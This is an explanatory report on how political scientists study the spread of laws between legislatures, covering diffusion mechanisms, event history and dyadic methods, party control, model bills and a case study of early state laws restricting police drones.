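# What predicts how restrictions on autonomous systems spread between legislatures

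## What it means for a law to spread, and how researchers measure it

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another will adopt it. Political scientists have studied it for more than half a century, at first mainly among the American states, where fifty legislatures face many of the same problems and can read one another's statutes. The research now also covers cities and countries, and policies on subjects such as lotteries, smoking bans and medical marijuana.

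American states and cities, along with national parliaments, have recently passed laws on drones, self-driving vehicles, facial recognition, police robots and artificial intelligence (AI). The newest are frontier AI laws, which place safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed them. Whether other legislatures will follow depends on what makes such laws spread, which is hard to determine because legislatures may pass similar laws independently.

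### Diffusion, convergence and coincidence

According to *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* (Gilardi 2016), political scientists largely agree that diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other jurisdictions systematically affect a government's own choice. This definition requires influence but not universal adoption, which can happen without any influence.

Convergence is an outcome in which laws in different places become more alike in content, whether or not one influenced another. Convergence and diffusion can each occur without the other. If two states respond to a rise in drone complaints with similar privacy laws, and neither knows of the other's, their laws have converged without diffusion. If a legislature drops its own bill after seeing a neighbor's law fail, the neighbor has influenced it, but the two states' laws have not become more alike.

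Diffusion is mainly confused with independent responses to a shared problem, which Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, call "spurious diffusion". One of their examples is the worldwide spread of American legal style, which other scholars explain without copying, by economic liberalization and political fragmentation within each country. The argument assumes that the problem has a fairly obvious solution, since otherwise it would be odd for many governments to arrive at the same one separately.

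Braun and Gilardi set out the difference in a small model. A government has an old policy and could switch to a new one. Let U(old) and U(new) stand for the payoff of each to the people in power, in votes and in their own policy goals. Let *m* and *n*, both between 0 and 1, stand for how well the old and the new policy work. Reform costs C, and an attempt at it succeeds with probability *p*. The government switches if

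*n* × U(new) − *m* × U(old) > C / *p*

An observer who sees only the statute book cannot tell whether a law spread from another state or passed for another reason. Suppose both payoffs are 10, *m* is 0.5, *n* is 0.6, C is 0.6 and *p* is 0.5. The left side is 1 and the right side is 1.2, so the legislature keeps its current policy. Now suppose a neighboring state reports good results with the new policy, and legislators raise their estimate of *n* to 0.7. The left side becomes 2 and they switch, which is diffusion. If instead no neighbor has done anything, but an accident shows that the old policy works worse than people thought, *m* falls to 0.4. The left side again becomes 2, and the legislature passes the same law.

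### Four mechanisms of influence

One government's laws can influence another's in several ways. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) separated four of them in a study of antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000.

Learning means that officials look at what a policy did elsewhere and adopt it if it seems to have worked. American states, for example, were more likely to copy children's health insurance programs from states that had raised coverage while keeping costs low. If officials learn this way, adoptions should follow evidence of success, which can come from distant places, and the effect should last for years.

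Competition means officials worry about losing business, residents or tax revenue to another jurisdiction. A small town may leave smoking in its restaurants alone because diners can easily drive to the next town. The effect should be strongest among places that share customers or firms, and should last as long as their laws differ. Competition can also make rules stricter. Gilardi describes the "California effect", in which a state with a very large market sets a strict standard and other states or countries adopt it.

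Imitation, which Gilardi and others call emulation, means copying a government in order to resemble it. A small city's council might ban smoking in public buildings because a big city nearby has done so and the council wants the same reputation. Shipan and Volden compare this to a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. If laws spread this way, smaller governments should copy larger or more prestigious ones soon after those governments act, and the effect should then fade.

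Coercion, or inducement from above, is pressure from a higher level of government. For example, the threat of losing federal highway money led states to raise their drinking ages. Researchers can recognize coercion by an abrupt change, at about the same time, among all the governments under one authority. The change can also be a halt in adoptions, as can happen under preemption, when a higher level of government displaces or forbids the laws of a lower one.

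Shipan and Volden found evidence of all four mechanisms. The table gives their estimates with each mechanism tested separately. Odds are the chance that a city adopts divided by the chance that it does not.

| Mechanism | Condition | Effect on a city's adoption of an antismoking law |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Ten more percent of the state's people live under such a local law | Odds 49% higher |
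| Competition | More people nearby live without the law, relative to the city's own population (one standard deviation) | Odds 33% lower |
| Imitation | The nearest bigger city has the law | Three times as likely |
| Coercion | The state has a similar law | Odds 26% lower |
| Coercion | The state preempts local laws | Odds 94% lower |

In a model that included all the mechanisms, the imitation effect shrank to less than half its earlier size, mostly because some of what had looked like imitation was learning. The two coercion effects barely changed. The results on timing were also consistent with the theory. With a two-year delay between one city's law and another's response, the imitation effect again fell by nearly half, while the learning and competition effects weakened by less than a quarter.

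Preemption stands out in these figures. The tobacco industry sought state preemption to win fights it was losing in city councils. In North Carolina, local governments rushed to pass their own rules before preemption took effect. The state's law left them a three-month window, in which they passed 89 rules, compared with 16 in all the time before.

City laws can also influence state laws. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, distinguish a snowball effect, in which local laws make a state law more likely, from a pressure valve effect, in which local laws reduce the demand for one. They found that the snowball effect prevailed in professional legislatures and the pressure valve effect in those with fewer resources.

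These measures are all indirect. Nobody recorded why a council voted as it did, and the learning measure captures only how much opportunity a city had to learn. Other researchers use the same indicators to measure different mechanisms. Gilardi reports a review of more than 100 diffusion studies in which geographic closeness was used to measure learning 10 times, emulation 11 times and competition 3 times. So a finding that states follow their neighbors does not by itself identify the mechanism.

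### Event history analysis

Most statistical studies of diffusion use event history analysis, which estimates each government's chance of adopting a policy in a given year if it has not already done so. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry introduced the method to the field in 1990 with a study of state lotteries. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) explains that before then, researchers tended to examine either conditions inside a state or influence from outside it, and rarely managed both.

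The researcher starts in the year of the first adoption and makes one row for each state in each year. The outcome column is 0 until the state adopts the law and 1 in the year it does. After that, the state leaves the data because it can no longer adopt for the first time. Other columns record that year's conditions, such as which party governed or how many neighbors already had the law. Here is an invented example with three states in a line, where A borders B and B borders C.

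| State | Year | Share of neighbors that already have the law | Adopts this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2021 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2022 | 1/2 | 1 |
| C | 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2023 | 1 | 0 |

State A has only one row, and State B has none after 2022. State C stays in the data to the end without adopting, so statisticians call it right-censored. It may pass the law in 2024 or never, and researchers cannot tell which from the data. The risk set, meaning the states that could still adopt, shrinks from three to two to one.

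The researcher then fits a model, most often a logistic regression. If *h* is the chance of adopting in a given year, the model has the form

log [*h* / (1 − *h*)] = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is a column of the table and each *b* is the weight that best fits the record. A weight of 0.7 on some condition means that it roughly doubles the odds of adoption. Researchers usually add terms for the passage of time, because the general chance of adoption tends to rise and then fall as a policy spreads.

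Berry and Berry found that lotteries in neighboring states, electoral politics and poor state finances all predicted whether a state would adopt a lottery. Their design's weakness is that it treats each state as a separate case. It accounts for influence between states only through variables such as the share of neighbors with a lottery, so the researcher has to decide in advance whose influence to look for.

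### Dyadic analysis

Dyadic analysis uses pairs of governments as its unit of analysis. Scholars of international relations used it to study which countries go to war with each other, and Craig Volden applied it to American state policy in 2006. Each pair appears twice, once with each government as the possible sender of a policy and the other as the possible receiver. Fifty states therefore make 2,450 ordered pairs per year.

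*Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* (Gilardi and Füglister, 2008) explains the coding with a made-up example in which the Swiss canton of Zurich changes from policy 1 to policy 2 in 2002.

| Receiver | Sender | Receiver's policy, 2001 and 2002 | Sender's policy, 2001 | Coded as imitation in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | Geneva | 1, then 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Zurich | Bern | 1, then 2 | 2 | Yes |
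| Zurich | Schwyz | 1, then 2 | 1 | No |
| Geneva | Zurich | 2, then 2 | 1 | No |

With thousands of such rows, researchers can estimate which pairs of governments grow more alike, such as those that share a border, a language or a governing party, or those in which the sender's policy has done well. This is the advantage over event history analysis, which makes relations between two governments awkward to include.

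The last column is labeled "imitation", though all that anyone has observed is greater similarity. Zurich made one decision, which the table credits to two senders, but its officials may have looked at only one of them or at neither. Boehmke (2009), in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?*, showed that counting similarity as imitation can badly exaggerate copying. When governments are all moving from no law to the same law, every late adopter becomes more like the early ones, even if it decides independently. Boehmke's remedy is to drop the pairs whose policies already match, since the receiver has nothing to copy. The problem is mildest for policies with many parts, where governments can move toward one another on some points and apart on others.

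### Text overlap

Researchers use text overlap, the share of wording that two bills have in common, as more direct evidence of copying. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, scored pairs of American state bills using an algorithm that finds similar sequences of text. A simpler method compares how often each word occurs in two bills, ignoring word order.

A long, unusual passage that appears in two bills is good evidence of a link between them, because drafters do not produce the same 200 words by chance. But the second bill may have copied the first, or both may have drawn on a third document. Dates rule out only some of these possibilities. A common source is especially likely where there is a model bill, a template that an interest group, company or association writes for legislators to introduce. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez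 and Kashin could look for such a source directly because they had nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobbying group.

Shared wording also doesn't prove that a law passed because of the copied text. A legislature already set on regulating drones may borrow another state's definitions to save its staff time. Software that looks for matching strings will miss a borrowed idea if the drafter rewrites every sentence. Newer procedures, including one that researchers have applied to AI bills, match passages by meaning instead. A very high similarity score can hide an important difference, since changing "shall" to "may" turns a duty into an option.

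### Why neighbors adopt together

Suppose two adjoining states restrict police robots within a year of each other. Legislators in the second may have followed the first. But the two states may simply have similar voters who wanted the same thing, one advocacy group may have lobbied in both capitals, or people in both states may have seen the same alarming video. Statisticians call this an identification problem because they can't tell from the data alone which explanation is right. In an event history analysis, all four can produce a positive estimated effect of neighboring states' adoption.

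Researchers can control for some rival explanations more easily than others. They can include measures of voters' ideology, income or party, which is why Shipan and Volden included city education levels, incomes and the share of residents who work in health services. A separate term for each year accounts for a news event that affects every state equally, but not fully for one that matters more in some regions. The COVID-19 pandemic is an extreme case of a shared event. *Closing Time!*, a study of state stay-at-home orders, follows the states day by day from March 14, 2020, the day after President Trump declared a national emergency. The last state in its data to adopt an order did so on April 7. Orders would be that close together if governors were watching one another, but also if they were responding only to the virus. The influence of a shared lobbyist is even harder to account for, because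 lobbying records are patchy and seldom included in the model.

In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) compared two versions of a model of policy choice, one in which governments learn from each other's experiments and one in which they learn only from their own. The two versions produced similar enough results that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting alone.

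A placebo test is better than counting neighbors. In this test, a researcher looks for diffusion where theory predicts none. Gilardi cites a study which found that human trafficking laws spread between countries with many road connections, as expected if a crackdown in one country diverts traffickers to the next. The researchers then checked whether roads also predicted the spread of related laws that would not divert traffickers, such as those on victim protection. Roads did not, which makes the original finding more believable. Experiments are stronger still, but researchers cannot assign laws to legislatures at random, and most of their experiments have studied officials' opinions. Gilardi judged in 2016 that very few diffusion studies in political science paid any attention to causal inference.

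### Early studies and late ones

Even a well-designed study can go wrong if it is done too soon. Mallinson and Jansa say that as peer reviewers they see analyses with only 8 to 12 adopting states. To test how this affects the results, they took 83 policies that at least 42 states had eventually adopted and ran an event history analysis on only the early adoptions of each. They then extended the data to the next year with an adoption and reran the analysis, repeating this until the end of the record.

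The estimated effect of neighboring adopters changed substantially until a policy had about 20 adopters, then stabilized. Statistical significance, usually defined as a *p*-value below 0.05, did not stabilize in the same way. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if the true effect were zero. Mallinson and Jansa had expected *p*-values to decline and stabilize as adoptions accumulated, an expectation they describe as "completely wrong". The neighbor effect was statistically significant at some point for only 22 of the 83 policies.

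Results differed widely across the 22 policies. For lotteries, the neighbor effect became significant at the second step and remained significant. For tougher shoplifting penalties, it was significant only at the second step, after which the *p*-value climbed above 0.9. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes in court, the effect was not significant with 30 adopters, then became significant, lost significance at 40 and regained it at 48. Ideological similarity to earlier adopters did no better as a predictor. For anti-hazing laws, it was significant only while between 16 and 19 states had adopted.

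Part of this is noise from small samples. Mallinson and Jansa also used one standard set of predictors for all 83 policies, and a model fitted to a particular policy might give steadier results. But they also offer a substantive explanation, that the causes of adoption change as a policy spreads. The first states to act tend to have resources and wide contacts. Regional networks matter most in the earlier stages, pressure to conform to ideological allies grows later, and the last states may hold out until their own politics change. An early study therefore describes the first states to act, and its results may not apply to later ones. For example, Mallinson and a coauthor found in 2018 that medical marijuana laws spread along ideological lines, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the work with more adoptions.

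Many policies never reach every state, so waiting for full adoption would mean studying only the successes, which gives a false picture of how laws spread. An interstate compact on health care, written in response to the Affordable Care Act, had reached just four conservative states when other researchers examined it. Mallinson and Jansa consider AI policy worth studying from the start, provided that nobody presents the early results as general. Only three states have adopted frontier AI laws, far too few for a separate event history analysis. Evidence about these laws has to come from the details of each case and from older technologies whose laws have had longer to spread.

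### Sorting the laws and their possible causes

To compare a drone law with an AI law, researchers need a common set of labels that are neither too broad nor too fine. Shipan and Volden faced the same choice when they studied antismoking laws. They settled on three types, because counting any antismoking law would have grouped unlike laws together and separating every variant would have left a nearly endless list.

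The most important distinction among laws on autonomous systems is between those that restrict and those that authorize. A restriction bans a use of a technology or attaches conditions to it, as when a state requires police to get a warrant before they fly a drone over a house. An authorizing law permits a use, such as driverless cars on public roads. Counts of these laws often also include laws that only set up a study, through a task force or commission, and laws that preempt local rules, as when a state forbids its cities to regulate drones. When one statute does several of these things, each part needs its own label. For example, a law that permits driverless cars, requires insurance for them and bars cities from adding rules authorizes, restricts and preempts, but a tally of "autonomous vehicle laws" would count it only as one more adoption.

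It also matters whether researchers count bills introduced or laws enacted. One legislator can introduce a bill, but enacting it takes majorities and usually a governor's signature. Influence can be strong when bills are introduced but weak by the time they come up for enactment. For instance, members of Congress from states that already have a policy are more likely to sponsor a national version, but Gilardi notes that this effect subsides later in the legislative process. Bill counts show what legislators are paying attention to, and can rise steeply while the number of laws hardly changes.

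Six conditions are the main candidates for predicting which governments act:

- Party control may decide whether a restriction passes, above all under unified state government, where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers.
- Neighboring adopters may supply an example or remove a competitive worry, although since 2000 political similarity has predicted the spread of state laws better than distance has.
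- Model bills lower the cost of drafting and can put the same text before many legislatures in one session.
- Incidents such as a crash or a wrongful arrest can serve as focusing events, sudden and visible occurrences that draw lawmakers' attention to a problem.
- Industry lobbying may stop a restriction or soften it, or may win a permissive state law that overrides stricter cities.
- Action by a higher level of government may forbid lower governments to legislate, pay them to do so, or, by its absence, leave them to fill the gap.

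## What predicts the spread of state laws in general

Party control and neighboring adopters are the easiest of the six conditions to compare because adoption dates and election results exist for every state over many decades. The broadest comparison, *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025), covers 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. Until about 2000, a state was most likely to adopt policies that nearby states already had. Since then, similar voting and shared party control have become better predictors than distance.

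### The policies and the states that start them

Most of the policies (549) come from a database that political scientists built to cover a fairly representative range of state laws. DellaVigna and Kim added 53 that economists had thought worth evaluating, which they found by searching 11,316 working papers. They kept only laws in 20 common areas, such as education, abortion, guns and taxes, and left out Alaska and Hawaii because records there are patchy.

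The data give the year each state adopted each policy, if it ever did. They don't cover a law's wording or later repeal, and a strict version of a policy counts the same as a weak one.

DellaVigna and Kim found no evidence for the theory that large, rich states start most new policies because they can best afford to work out a new law. California started the most, but small Connecticut was also near the top, while Texas and Florida were in the middle. States with a larger share of city residents started more policies both before and after 1990. Since 1990, states that vote more Republican have been more likely to start policies that other Republican-voting states later adopt, and the same holds for Democratic-voting states.

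To see how policies spread from there, DellaVigna and Kim first looked at the earliest ten adopters of each one. They used a statistic called Geary's C, which divides the share of similar pairs of states that differ (one has the law and the other doesn't) by the share of all pairs that differ. A value below 1 means that adopters cluster. Suppose five states lie in a row, bordering states count as similar, and the first three adopt a law. One of the four bordering pairs differs, as do six of all ten pairs, so C is 1/4 divided by 6/10, or 5/12. If the first, third and fifth states adopt instead, every bordering pair differs and C is 5/3.

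States that adopted policies early clustered geographically in every period. Early adopters of the typical policy did not cluster by presidential vote until the 2000s. But neighboring states often vote alike, so this test cannot separate the effects of geography from those of politics.

### The model and its similarity score

To separate them, DellaVigna and Kim used event history analysis. For each year in which a state could still adopt a policy, their model is

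log [*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *η* + Π*X* + *β*₁*s*₁ + *β*₂*s*₂ + *β*₃*s*₃ + *β*₄*s*₄

where *P* is the chance that the state adopts that year. The term *η* is the policy's own baseline rate in that decade, and *X* holds traits of the state, such as income and population. Each *s* is a score for how much states similar to this one have already adopted, and each *β* is the weight on that score. The four scores use different kinds of similarity:

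- Geography counts the nearest third of the other states.
- Demographics counts the third most alike in population, income, urban share, and employment in farming and manufacturing.
- Vote share counts the third with the closest Republican vote in the last two presidential elections.
- Party control counts the states with the same type of government, which can be unified Democratic, unified Republican or divided.

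The score runs from −1 to +1. It is the probability that random adoption would have produced fewer adopters among the similar states, minus the probability that it would have produced more. For geography, suppose that *A* of the other 47 states have the law and that *a* of these are among the nearest 15. The chance of exactly that split is

C(15, *a*) × C(32, *A* − *a*) / C(47, *A*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*.

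If 5 of a law's 16 adopters are among the nearest 15 states, that is about what chance would produce. DellaVigna and Kim put the probability of fewer at 0.38 and of more at 0.37, for a score of 0.01. (An exact calculation with the formula gives 0.35 and 0.39, for a score of −0.04, which is also close to zero.) If 10 of the 16 are among the nearest 15, the probability of fewer is 0.998 and of more is 0.0002, for a score of about 0.998. The score would hardly be higher with 14, because 10 is already strong evidence of clustering.

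The score can also be high when very few states have adopted a law. If only one state has, the formula gives 0.68 when that state is among the nearest 15 and −0.32 when it is farther away. The model accounts separately for the share of all states that have adopted the law.

### What changed after 2000

All four scores use the same scale, so their weights are comparable. The table gives the estimates for each decade. The party control row applies to states under unified government.

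| | 1950s–60s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party control | −0.19 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Vote share | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Geography | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Demographics | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Average yearly chance of adoption | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

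A weight of 0.64 means that when the party control score rises from 0 to 1, the odds of adopting that year are e^0.64, or about 1.9, times as high. A state with a 5 percent chance of adopting has odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 1.9 gives odds of about 0.10, or a chance of about 9 percent, so adoption in any one year is still unlikely. The same increase in the geography score would raise the 5 percent chance to about 7.4 percent, and the same increase in the demographic score would raise it to about 6 percent.

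The increase in the political weights since the 1980s and 1990s is statistically clear. The order of the predictors within the 2010s is less certain because the 95 percent confidence intervals for party control (about 0.42 to 0.86) and geography (about 0.26 to 0.58) overlap. Party control has no such effect in states with divided government, which do not tend to follow other divided states.

The rise in the average yearly chance of adoption from 0.03 to 0.05 increases a state's chance of adopting within ten years from 26 percent to 40 percent, assuming the yearly chance stays constant over the decade. Most of the recent gain in speed came from policies that reached between 11 and 20 states in their first decade, while the share of policies that reached more than 20 states did not grow. This pattern is consistent with laws now spreading quickly through the states of one party and then slowing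 down.

DellaVigna and Kim illustrated the change by simulating the spread of an imaginary policy that California adopts in 2000. With the weights of the 1990s, the policy spreads through the West and to some states that resemble California in other ways, such as Florida. With the weights of the 2010s, it spreads mainly to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast. Utah and Arizona, which are close to California but voted differently, become less likely to adopt it.

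### Parties, voters and results

States controlled by the same party may adopt the same laws simply because their voters want the same things. DellaVigna and Kim tested this in the 33 states with enough survey respondents, using two long-running national opinion surveys, other measures of public opinion, and data on migration between states. For the 2000s and 2010s together, adding these measures cut the weight on vote share from 0.41 to 0.29 and the weight on geography from 0.22 to 0.09. The weight on party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They conclude that the pressure now comes more from parties than from voters.

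Evidence that a policy works seems to make little difference to how much party control matters. Among policies that economists had evaluated, the recent weight on party control was 0.59 for those with good effects and 0.62 for those with bad, mixed or no effects. The sample is small, with fewer than 20 policies in each group, but party should matter less for policies with good effects if legislators mainly learned from results.

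A state's politics predicted whether and when it expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. From 2014 the federal government paid the full cost of covering newly eligible adults, and later 90 percent. Republican-voting states were slower to expand or refused, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit. When Medicaid began in 1966, also with federal money, a state's politics did not predict when it joined.

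DellaVigna and Kim also studied what happens when a state moves from divided to unified government. They classified policies as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral by how the states that already had them voted. In the four years after each of the 118 moves between 1990 and 2020, the yearly chance of adopting a policy that leaned toward the new governing party rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with policies that leaned the other way. That is a large increase, since the average yearly chance was 5 percent. The chance of adopting neutral policies did not change, so unified government does not seem to speed up lawmaking in general. The 141 moves between 1950 and 1989 had no partisan effect.

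DellaVigna and Kim treat only this event study as evidence of cause. They warn that the rest of their work mostly describes patterns, so the weights cannot distinguish one state's influence on another from a shared problem or lobbyist. The event study also has a weakness, because an election that gives one party full control may reflect a change in what voters want.

The hazard model also leaves out policies with fewer than five adopters by the end of the data, and those whose adoptions span less than three years. It therefore includes the early years of policies that later spread, but not of policies that stalled. This means the weights help to predict which states will adopt a law next if it spreads, but are much less useful for predicting whether a law with two or three adopters will spread.

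### How much neighbors still matter

Other research also shows that politics has gained influence relative to geography, but the findings differ on how. Mallinson's *Who Are Your Neighbors?* (2021) examined 556 policies that states adopted between 1960 and 2014, and found that the influence of bordering states declined while that of ideologically similar states stayed fairly stable. DellaVigna and Kim found that the influence of geography held steady while that of politics rose. The difference may come partly from definitions. Mallinson counted only states that share a border, whereas DellaVigna and Kim counted the nearest third of the country, which includes many states that do not.

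Mallinson's *What Do We Know About How Policies Spread?* (2021) summarizes a meta-analysis that pooled results from 507 models in 185 articles published between 1990 and 2018. On average, states were more likely to adopt a policy if their neighbors had it, and less likely if past adopters were ideologically distant. Republican control and divided government also made adoption less likely. But Mallinson found signs that studies that find no neighbor effect often go unpublished, so the published average effect is probably too high. That would fit Mallinson and Jansa's finding that few widely adopted policies showed significant neighbor effects.

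The results also differed by type of policy. Regulatory policies are the group closest to restrictions on technology. States with more liberal citizens were more likely to adopt them, and states with Republican control or divided government were less likely to. Bordering states and ideologically similar states strongly influenced the adoption of morality policies, such as those on abortion.

Officials may not pay special attention to policies adopted nearby. In two field experiments, Cruz and Pereira gave local politicians in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States information about new policies and varied where the early adopters were. They found no reliable evidence that politicians were more interested in learning about a policy when the adopters were close. If the same is true of state legislators, neighboring states may pass similar laws more because they share conditions,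 or because of which news reaches legislators, than because legislators prefer nearby examples.

### Model bills and legislative staff

DellaVigna and Kim had no bill texts, so they could not tell whether states of the same party were copying one another or copying the same lobby group. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) examined the wording of nearly 400 bills that states passed on 12 policies between 1982 and 2014. Six of the policies had a model bill. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a business-backed group that writes conservative model bills, wrote one for "stand your ground" laws, which allow deadly force in self-defense. The tobacco company Reynolds American wrote one banning e-cigarette sales to minors.

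Hansen and colleagues scored each bill's similarity to those of all earlier adopters, from 0 (no words in common) to 100 (identical word counts), and kept the highest score. Their statistical model first estimates whether a state adopts a policy, then how much it copies. States were more likely to adopt policies that had a model bill, and the resulting laws scored about 9 points higher.

Each group has only six policies, so other differences between the groups could explain part of this. When the researchers added a separate term for each policy, the estimate for similarity became too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

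Splitting the sample by whether a policy had a model bill showed a sharper contrast. Having a bordering state that had already adopted the policy strongly predicted adoption when there was no model bill (a coefficient of 0.81), but not when there was one (−0.01). Ideological distance from the first adopter showed the opposite pattern, with a coefficient of −1.17 with a model bill and −0.01 without one. These coefficients are on a different scale from DellaVigna and Kim's. Perhaps legislators who get a draft from a national group have less need for a neighbor's law, and such groups mostly reach legislators who already agree with them.

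Work on other policies is consistent with this. An article on a London School of Economics blog (LSE 2015) describes two issues on which state legislators tended to start from interest groups' model bills rather than from what other states had tried. Linder and colleagues compared the text of about 500,000 state bills and found more shared wording between bills whose sponsors were ideologically similar. Republicans' bills also resembled one another more than Democrats' bills did.

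Legislatures with less staff and time tend to copy more. Hansen and colleagues used an index of legislative professionalism, which combines staff, session length and pay. Their model predicts that a law from California, at the top of the index, will score 20.7 points lower for similarity to earlier laws than one from New Hampshire, at the bottom. Spending on staff looked like the main reason, but that result did not hold up in a more robust version of the model. In 2014, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez similarly found that model bills from ALEC, a business-backed group, appealed most to conservative legislators and to those with little time or staff to write their own.

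Legislatures can copy mistakes along with a bill's text. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model bill. Other legislatures copy most of a law but change its scope. Oklahoma's 2011 stand your ground law scored 88 in a comparison with Florida's, but it extended the right to use deadly force to people at work.

### Incidents

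Research on focusing events, such as disasters, finds that they reliably draw attention to a problem, but that new laws depend on who is ready to use that attention. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared how Congress responded to several kinds of disaster. Earthquakes led to more debate about prevention than hurricanes did, partly because an organized community of scientists and engineers already had proposals to promote.

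*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) found that state legislators introduced about 15 percent more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. The number of laws tightening gun rules did not increase significantly, but states with Republican-controlled legislatures passed more laws loosening them. The effect on enacted laws thus depended on which party was in power.

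Party also shaped how states responded to the COVID-19 pandemic. DellaVigna and Kim ran their model week by week on 76 state policies, such as mask rules and school closures, from October 2019 to August 2021. Similar party control was an especially strong predictor of adoption. For 28 vaccination policies that states had adopted since 1980, geography and demographics predicted adoption, but party control and vote share did not.

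### Industry pressure and higher levels of government

There is less general evidence on industry lobbying. DellaVigna and Kim name lobbyists as one possible reason for the growing role of parties but do not test this. *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy* (Matthews and Boehmke, 2026), a review of articles from a state politics journal, discusses one by Julianna Pacheco. She proposes that states compete when a policy has clear costs and free-ride when other states' policies benefit them. Legislators therefore have a reason to wait if they believe that a restriction will drive away a company, or if they expect a larger state's rule to protect their own residents.

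Matthews and Boehmke also describe work by Craig Volden showing that states abandon laws that have failed elsewhere, especially in ideologically similar states. A restriction that is costly or unenforceable in the first state to adopt it could discourage the states most likely to copy it.

Mallinson's meta-analysis found that federal intervention made states less likely to adopt governance policies, but it does not report the same effect for regulatory policies. Medicaid shows that states can refuse even a generous federal offer when their governing party objects. Preemption is harder to refuse, as it was with city antismoking laws.

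### Expectations for a new technology law

These findings give each predictor an expectation that a new law on drones, vehicles or AI can meet or fail.

| Predictor | Expectation for a new technology law | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Party control | After the first few adoptions, states under the same party follow first. Restrictions pass less often under Republican or divided government. | Early adopters include similar numbers of states under each party. |
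| Neighboring adopters | The effect is modest, and close to zero where a model bill exists. | The law crosses borders between states under different parties. |
| Model bills | More states adopt, with similar wording, especially where legislators have few staff. | Bills on the same subject share little text, or the model bill gains no adoptions. |
| Incidents | Bills increase soon afterward. Laws follow mainly where the governing party already favored them. | States under both parties enact similar restrictions after the same event. |
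| Industry lobbying | States that fear losing firms delay restrictions or pass weaker ones. | States that depend most on the industry pass the strictest laws. |
| Higher-level action | Preemption stops adoptions abruptly. Federal money persuades fewer states when their governing party objects. | Adoptions continue at the same rate after preemption. |

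## Drone laws in American states and cities

In February 2012, Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to open the country's airspace much more widely to drones. In 2013, during the first full round of state legislative sessions after that order, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2013) counted about 96 drone bills in 43 states, most of them about privacy. The typical bill required police to get a warrant before using a drone to gather evidence.

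### The first two years of warrant laws

Florida legislators started earliest, moving a bill through several committees in January 2013, before their session had opened. But Virginia enacted the first law, on April 3, according to a legislative count quoted by the conservative magazine The New American. The law placed a two-year moratorium on police drones, with exceptions for emergencies and training. *Status of Domestic Drone Legislation in the States* (Bohm, 2013) recorded that nine states had restricted police drones by the end of the year. Four more followed in the first half of 2014, and DroneLife (2014) reported that Alaska joined them in September.

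States adopted drone laws unusually fast. Nine of the 50 states, or 18 percent, did so in one year, and the next five were 12 percent of the remaining 41. DellaVigna and Kim's average for state policies in the 2010s was 5 percent a year.

The later laws were also weaker. In *Regulating Law Enforcement's Use of Drones*, Smith (2015) sorted the laws by how they treat exceptions. Virginia and North Carolina imposed moratoriums, and the other 12 states required warrants. Seven of the 12 wrote their own lists of exceptions. Florida's short list allowed flights without a warrant to counter a terrorist threat, prevent imminent harm or stop a suspect's escape. The remaining five states (Alaska, Iowa, Montana, Utah and Wisconsin) relied mainly on standards that courts had already set for searches.

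Those standards allow police a lot of surveillance without a warrant. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court held that officers in a plane 1,000 feet up needed no warrant to look for marijuana in a fenced yard. Smith concludes that the laws in Iowa, Montana, Utah and Wisconsin do not meaningfully limit police beyond what the Constitution already requires. Only one of the nine laws from 2013 relied on the courts in this way, compared with four of the five from 2014. A simple count of adoptions therefore overstates how far the restriction spread.

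McNeal (2016) objects to all of these laws because they regulate drones instead of surveillance. Police in some of these states could still use sophisticated equipment on a crewed aircraft to watch people, but could not use a drone to photograph a crash.

### Party control and neighboring states

The table sorts the 14 states by the year they acted and the party in control at the time. It counts Virginia as Republican because a Republican lieutenant governor could break ties in its evenly divided senate.

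| Year | Unified Republican | Unified Democratic | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Florida, Idaho, North Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, Virginia | Illinois, Oregon | Montana |
| 2014 | Alaska, Indiana, Utah, Wisconsin | None | Iowa |

Republicans controlled almost twice as many state governments as Democrats in 2013, which partly explains why more Republican governments passed laws restricting police use of drones. But they also passed them at a higher rate. About four in ten unified Republican governments had done so by the end of 2014, compared with about one in seven Democratic ones. Mallinson's meta-analysis found the reverse for regulatory policies. The results may differ because these drone laws restrict the police rather than businesses.

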